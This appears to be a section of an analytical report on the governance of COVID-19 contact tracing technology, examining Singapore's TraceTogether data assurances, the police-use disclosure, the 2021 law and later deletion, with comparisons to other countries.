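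They also warned that movements alone can identify people, since only one person may regularly travel between a particular house and office. They cited *Unique in the Crowd*, a 2013 mobility study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, in which two points, each a place and time, singled out half of the people. Naming the person behind a record would still require outside information, such as where they were on two particular occasions, which an employer or neighbour could easily know.

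This is strong evidence against publishing individual movement records with the names removed, but weaker evidence against publishing aggregated data, because a table of how many people were in each district does not link one person's locations together. Such a table can still expose someone if a count is very small, such as when only one phone was in an area overnight. Findlay and Remolina accepted that aggregated data carries less risk, but wanted its producers to publish their methods, name the recipients and consult independent experts before sharing it. They noted that adding random errors to the figures protects privacy but can make decisions based on them less accurate.

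The 2013 result has even less bearing on decentralised Bluetooth matching, which does not need to record locations. Findlay and Remolina reported that others had disputed claims that storing data on phones protects privacy, but they did not develop the point. Bradford and colleagues noted that an app's server could still detect the internet address of a user who reported an infection, and that other tracking software on a phone could link its Bluetooth codes to the device. These risks justify supervision, but decentralised matching still leaves much less data to delete after the pandemic.

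### Relying on existing law and regulators

Bradford and colleagues thought the GDPR already offered a workable model for contact tracing. They considered its broad scope an advantage in an emergency because its principles, such as purpose limitation, data minimisation and storage limits, apply to new technology without new legislation. The regulation requires organisations to have a lawful basis for using personal data and to assess high-risk uses. People can see, correct and erase their data, complain to an independent regulator and seek compensation in court.

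Bradford and colleagues contrasted this with the United States, where the main health privacy law covers data held by health providers and businesses working for them. That law would probably not apply when users reported their own infections through an app. Bradford and colleagues argued that such gaps could slow the introduction of tracing apps, since patients and health agencies might hesitate to share data without knowing who could use it later.

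Findlay and Remolina argued for a new agency because they considered the technologies and the scale of data sharing too unusual for existing arrangements, and because many data protection agencies had no power over the public sector. The second reason is much stronger. Singapore's data protection law generally excluded public agencies, so the existing regulator could not have supervised the health ministry's use of tracing data without a change in the law. India had no general data protection law. Neither problem arose in the European Union, where a new commissioner would have duplicated much of what regulators could already do.

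The GDPR is less strict than Findlay and Remolina's proposals about reusing data. Bradford and colleagues noted that it may allow organisations to reuse data for other compatible purposes if they pseudonymise it, which means replacing identifying details with codes and keeping the key separately. Findlay and Remolina wanted data erased once its original purpose had ended, unless a review approved an extension.

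They anticipated objections about cost and state power. On cost, they conceded that the Commissioner could sit inside a permanent data protection agency and share its staff and systems. They expected the legislation to be "simple and uncontentious" because the Commissioner's duties would be narrow. That seems optimistic, since the Commissioner could refuse a health ministry a licence during a pandemic. Placing the Commissioner inside an existing agency would help only if that agency had authority over the government.

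On state power, they replied that the self-regulation units and civil society initiatives were mainly forms of self-regulation, and that promoters would act before any of the three bodies had to. This answer works better for companies than for governments. In the same paper, they wrote that neither self-regulation nor community activism could adequately deal with state surveillance, and that doing so required a powerful independent agency.

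Findlay put more emphasis on law in his own paper on ethics and the rule of law. According to a summary by the SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance, he argued that ethical principles needed support from public participation in emergency policymaking and from legal remedies for people whose rights a measure had infringed.

In the abstract of their 2022 chapter, Findlay and Remolina kept the self-regulation units and the civil society initiatives but replaced the COVID Personal Data Commissioner with "an independent agency". The agency would research data problems that arose as "control situations" ended. The new wording no longer ties the role to one disease, which makes it easier to place inside a permanent regulator.

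## Public trust and the later use of tracing data

Wee and Findlay wrote about the link between responsible data use and public cooperation while tracing tools were still in use. They argued that distrust was making the technology less effective, and that governments could rebuild confidence only by letting citizens take part in decisions about it.

### What people objected to

The two authors gathered newspaper articles, social media posts, app store reviews, open letters from rights groups, published surveys and academic papers from many countries, and sorted the complaints into six themes. They did not conduct a survey of their own.

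| Theme | One of the examples |
|---|---|
| The data collected | Singaporeans remained wary after a 2018 cyberattack in which hackers copied the records of 1.5 million patients |
| The conduct of authorities | Australian officials wrongly said that their app, COVIDSafe, collected only contacts within a set distance, and apparently never corrected this |
| The design of the tools | Users of China's health codes could not get mistaken red codes changed |
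| Rights and liberties | South Korean media identified a gay club that an infected person had visited, and harassment of LGBTQ people followed |
| The role of private companies | Apple and Google would not adapt their system to France's centralised app |
| Life after the pandemic | Moscow police enforced quarantine with 170,000 facial recognition cameras, which could become a normal part of city life |

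Such material shows what people complained about and sometimes why, but not how many people agreed. The appendix reproduces ten reviews of TraceTogether, most of them complaints, several of them about battery drain or Bluetooth faults. Yet the app averaged 4.0 stars from more than 7,000 reviewers on Google's store and 3.8 from about 240 on Apple's. Wee and Findlay acknowledged that selected reviews may not represent all users, and that news coverage may have filtered the opinions they found.

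The main survey cited for Singapore suggests more support than concern. The Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore research centre, found that about 60% of respondents wanted to make TraceTogether or a similar app compulsory. Slightly under half would accept the government tracking their phones for contact tracing without their consent. Self-employed and part-time workers were more worried because they thought tracking could affect their livelihoods. Respondents were also unclear about what data the government collected, so their support may have depended on their assumptions about it.

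The paper noted that SafeEntry, which was compulsory, caused less disquiet than TraceTogether, which was then voluntary. The authors suggested that people felt more in control when they scanned a code themselves than when an app ran constantly in the background. They conceded that this control could be illusory, since people have to enter some buildings. Nobody had tested the explanation, but if it is correct, a formal right to refuse may reassure people less than being able to see when a tool is collecting data.

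### The case for including citizens

Wee and Findlay described a vicious cycle in which distrust reduces uptake, low uptake makes the app less useful, and poor results further reduce confidence in the government. To break it, they wanted citizens to take part in designing, running and eventually closing down the technology.

Their main example was Taiwan. Howard Wu, an engineer, built an online map that showed which pharmacies had face masks, using information from the public. Audrey Tang, the digital minister, took the idea to the premier and released official data so that other volunteer programmers could improve on it. One team added voice control for people with impaired vision. Taiwan had recorded only 489 infections among nearly 24 million people when they wrote, and they attributed this to civic cooperation.

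Taiwan's map of mask supplies is good evidence that volunteers can improve a public service quickly. It is weaker evidence about surveillance, because it does not record whom people have met. Taiwan's low infection count could also have had many other causes.

Legal protection did not secure confidence in Australia's COVIDSafe app or keep all of its data within the health system. In May 2020, Parliament amended the Privacy Act to protect the data, with criminal penalties for misuse. Officials in the state of Victoria still stopped using the app for a time as a second wave grew, and attributed this to community pressure. In a later summary of their paper, Wee and Findlay added that Australian intelligence agencies had "incidentally" collected COVIDSafe data during the app's first six months, although nobody had decrypted or used it.

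### The assurances about TraceTogether

Singapore had also relied on assurances. In a 2021 parliamentary speech, *TraceTogether and police investigations*, the opposition MP Gerald Giam quoted the original privacy statement, which said the health ministry would use shared TraceTogether data solely to trace people who might have been exposed to the virus. He also recalled that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, had told a press conference in June 2020 that the data was "only used for contact tracing". *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes Balakrishnan as saying that same month that there was "no intention" to use the app or token to catch people breaking existing rules.

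Users already had less control than the word "voluntary" suggested. Wee and Findlay pointed out that anyone who tested positive had to share their records with health officials, and that refusing was an offence under the Infectious Diseases Act.

On 4 January 2021, an MP asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, said they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code allowed the police to obtain any data for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Giam found that the privacy statement had changed that afternoon to mention criminal investigations.

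Balakrishnan addressed Parliament the next day. Section 20 of the Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and it applied to TraceTogether as it did to phone and bank records. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." He told MPs that the police could get the data only by requiring a person to hand over a phone or token, which deleted its records after 25 days. According to CSIS, ministers admitted that the police had already used TraceTogether data in a murder case.

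Police use of the data was repurposing, since the government had collected it to trace infections. Findlay and his co-authors had warned about expansive goals and undeclared agreements to share data, but on Balakrishnan's account nobody had planned this use. A general police power under the Code predated the app and applied to its data automatically. A privacy statement could not prevent that, because only legislation could exempt the data from the Code.

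### The 2021 law

The government admitted its error and promised legislation on 8 January in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). It introduced an urgent bill on 1 February, and Parliament held the second and third readings the next day.

The official summary, MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), set out the new rules. Public agencies could use identifiable data from TraceTogether and SafeEntry only for contact tracing, whatever other laws said. The exception was for investigations and court proceedings concerning seven categories of serious offence:

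- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where there is reason to expect imminent harm to others
- kidnapping, abduction and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

An official or contractor who misused the data could face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The maximum fine was four times the maximum under the Public Sector (Governance) Act. After the pandemic ended, agencies had to stop collecting the data and delete identifiable records "as soon as practicable". The law did not restrict the use of de-identified data for research.

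In Parliament, Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the mistake and said his enthusiasm for the technology had left him "blindsided" (Malay Mail, 2021). Leong Mun Wai of the opposition Progress Singapore Party still opposed the bill and urged the government to keep its original promise, as Fan (2021) reported in *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*. A Workers' Party speaker raised a more practical objection. Whether the police could use the data in a rioting case might depend on how badly somebody was hurt, and the speaker did not want the investigator alone to make that judgement (Workers' Party, 2021).

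Answering questions about safeguards at the end of the debate, Tan said in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill Wrap-Up Speech* that only officers of at least inspector rank could request the data, and that the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve every request. Both checks were inside the police force, whereas under Findlay and Remolina's proposals the police would have applied to an independent commissioner.

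The law narrowed what the police could do under the Code, but it still allowed more than the government had promised in 2020. The same bill, the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), also extended the government's power to impose public health restrictions under Part 7 of the 2020 Act until April 2022.

Six months later, Findlay wrote a CNA commentary on the limits of TraceTogether and SafeEntry but did not discuss the disclosure. The centre's online summary of the disquiet paper, last updated in April 2021, also omits the disclosure.

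### Closure and deletion

The government dismantled the systems in stages. The health ministry stopped uploading Bluetooth records on 26 April 2022, according to MOH's written answer *TraceTogether Data* (2023). In February 2023, the government told people they could uninstall the app and return their tokens. Gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic* (2023) said that the ministry had deleted past identifiable data from both systems. But it kept registration details, including names and mobile numbers, so that it could restart the systems if a more dangerous variant appeared.

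This resembled a compromise in the disquiet paper. Wee and Findlay wanted the government to phase out the technology and destroy the data, but accepted that it could "mothball" both if it needed to prepare for another pandemic. This was weaker than Findlay's position a few months earlier, when he and other colleagues had called for permanent erasure. Singapore mothballed the technology and the registration details, but not the records of contacts and visits.

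MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) announced that the government had deleted all personal contact tracing data by 1 February 2024, except TraceTogether data from a murder case in May 2020. The New Paper's *TraceTogether, SafeEntry discontinued* reported that officials had also deleted the registration details and dismantled the supporting infrastructure. The police will keep the murder-case data indefinitely, in case anyone needs it to support or challenge the conviction.

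This exception is reasonable because destroying evidence could harm a convicted person as well as the prosecution. The rest of the deletion is harder to check because the public has only the government's statement that it happened. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for a published audit, which Findlay and Remolina's commissioner could have carried out.

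### Whether surveillance outlasted the emergency

Singapore's record only partly supports the warning that emergency surveillance would persist. The police used tracing data for another purpose during the pandemic, and the government kept registration details for about a year after it stopped using the systems, but it eventually closed both systems and deleted almost all the data. The wider control powers lasted longer than digital tracing. In March 2023, a month after the government stopped using the systems, ministers asked Parliament to extend these powers, set out in Part 7, for another year, as Puthucheary (2023) explained in *Opening Speech by Dr Janil Puthucheary*.

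South Korea provides stronger support for the warning. Its privacy law required organisations to delete personal data once they had used it for its intended purpose, but Wee and Findlay reported that the government admitted in 2020 to keeping patients' data permanently after the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. They did not describe any new use of the records, so this is clearer evidence of indefinite retention than of repurposing. In Singapore, by contrast, the data was deleted in 2024, but police had already used it in 2020.

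Norway acted much faster. Its first app, Smittestopp, launched in April 2020 and uploaded users' GPS positions to a central server. In June the data protection authority objected, and the public health institute stopped collecting data and said it would delete what it had. This supports Findlay and Remolina's demand for independent oversight of government, although in Norway an existing regulator provided it.

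### Whether distrust reduced uptake

More people joined TraceTogether after the disclosure, which suggests that distrust did not have a strong effect on uptake. About 16% of people had downloaded the app by April 2020, and participation was 78% when Balakrishnan spoke on 5 January 2021. By 1 February, MDDI put it at more than 80%. A later parliamentary answer, Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021), gave a figure of 4,923,054 for the end of April, in a country of about five and a half million people. By January 2022, almost everyone over the age of six had enrolled, according to The Star's *Nearly all in Singapore are on Covid-19 contact tracing programme TraceTogether* (2022).

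These figures are weak evidence of trust, because the government had made it increasingly difficult to go without the app or token. In October 2020, it made 70% uptake a condition of further reopening and announced that TraceTogether check-ins would become compulsory. Some places still accepted identity cards or other apps, but only until May 2021. The Star reported that about 3,000 users, fewer than one in a thousand, deregistered in 2021. Many others may have wanted to leave but needed the app or token to enter shops and offices.

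There were some signs of distrust despite the high enrolment. Rice Media's *Forget The TraceTogether Data* cited a survey from shortly before the disclosure in which 32% of Singaporeans doubted that the government would use the data only for COVID-19. Wee and Findlay reported that some people had removed the batteries from their tokens. It is impossible to say how much the disclosure reduced trust without a survey that asked the same question before and after January 2021. The figures still show that a government can achieve high enrolment without full trust if it makes refusal inconvenient enough.

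Enrolment did not guarantee cooperation, however, as the karaoke lounge and fishery port clusters of July 2021 showed. In the CNA commentary, Findlay called Singapore's system one of the best subscribed in the world and thought it wrong to blame the technology for not being intrusive enough. Tracing could not reveal what happened in a lounge whose owner ignored the rules, and pursuing customers could cause trouble in families who did not know about the visits. He also suggested wider testing and monitoring of wastewater, which can detect an outbreak without relying on anyone to carry a working token.

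The commentary also put more responsibility on the public than the disquiet paper had. Wee and Findlay had stressed in 2020 what the promoters of surveillance needed to explain, but by July 2021 Findlay was calling diligent compliance with TraceTogether and SafeEntry "a must". These positions are compatible if good explanations lead to compliance, but the commentary did not discuss whether the police disclosure had made people less willing to cooperate.

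A nine-country comparison by Hutler, Blasimme and colleagues (2022), *Assessing the Governance of Digital Contact Tracing in Response to COVID-19*, casts doubt on how much privacy protection increases uptake. It identified two approaches. Australia, France, Italy and Switzerland passed specific rules based on data protection law and kept their apps voluntary. Ghana, Israel, South Africa and South Korea used emergency or security powers to collect location data directly from phone networks without users' consent. The United States had no national system.

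In the countries with voluntary apps, fewer people used them than expected. Hutler and colleagues suggested that constant discussion of privacy may have made people more suspicious, and cited studies in which people avoided the apps mainly because they saw little benefit. They thought governments should have said more about how an app could protect other people. But they also found that the emergency approach sacrificed transparency and accountability. In Israel, the Supreme Court ruled that the security agency's phone tracking needed legislation.

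The comparison weakens the disquiet paper's claim that principled design improves trust and therefore effectiveness. It does not disprove the claim, because the researchers compared laws and did not measure how each law affected uptake. The voluntary apps might have done even worse without privacy protection. Germany's experience suggests that good design has a limited effect. Wee and Findlay described wide praise for the transparency of Germany's app, but its more than 15 million users made up less than a fifth of the population.

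### Whether the apps reduced infections

An app can still be useful when uptake is modest. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues evaluated the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales in a 2021 *Nature* paper. The app was voluntary and used Apple and Google's decentralised system. About 28% of the population used it regularly from its launch in late September 2020 to the end of that year, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings.

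The researchers estimated its effect in two ways. They first modelled how many infections the warnings had prevented, using the share of warned users who later tested positive and assumptions about how many stayed at home. This gave about 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000). They then compared similar neighbouring local areas with different uptake, which gave about 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000).

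Both methods suggest a substantial benefit, but the second estimate is twice the first, and neither came from a randomised trial. The comparison could not fully rule out that people in areas with high uptake were also more careful in other ways. Several of the researchers had also argued for digital tracing in 2020. Still, the results are much stronger evidence than the modelling available when Findlay began writing, and they came from a decentralised app.

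Singapore published less evidence of this kind. MDDI said in 2021 that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. The figure does not separate the effect of TraceTogether from the effects of SafeEntry and more experienced staff. MOH still relied primarily on interviews in July 2021, according to its *Contact tracing for persons who opt out of TraceTogether* (2021).

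In May 2026, an MP asked how many cases TraceTogether had identified that conventional tracing would have missed. The Ministry of Health replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's contribution to COVID-19 contact tracing* (2026) that it no longer had detailed data because it had deleted the records. Deletion therefore had a drawback, which Findlay and colleagues had recognised when they discussed keeping data for future outbreaks. But the MP asked for totals, which identify nobody. The 2021 law allowed agencies to use de-identified data for research, so officials could have calculated these totals before deleting the personal records.
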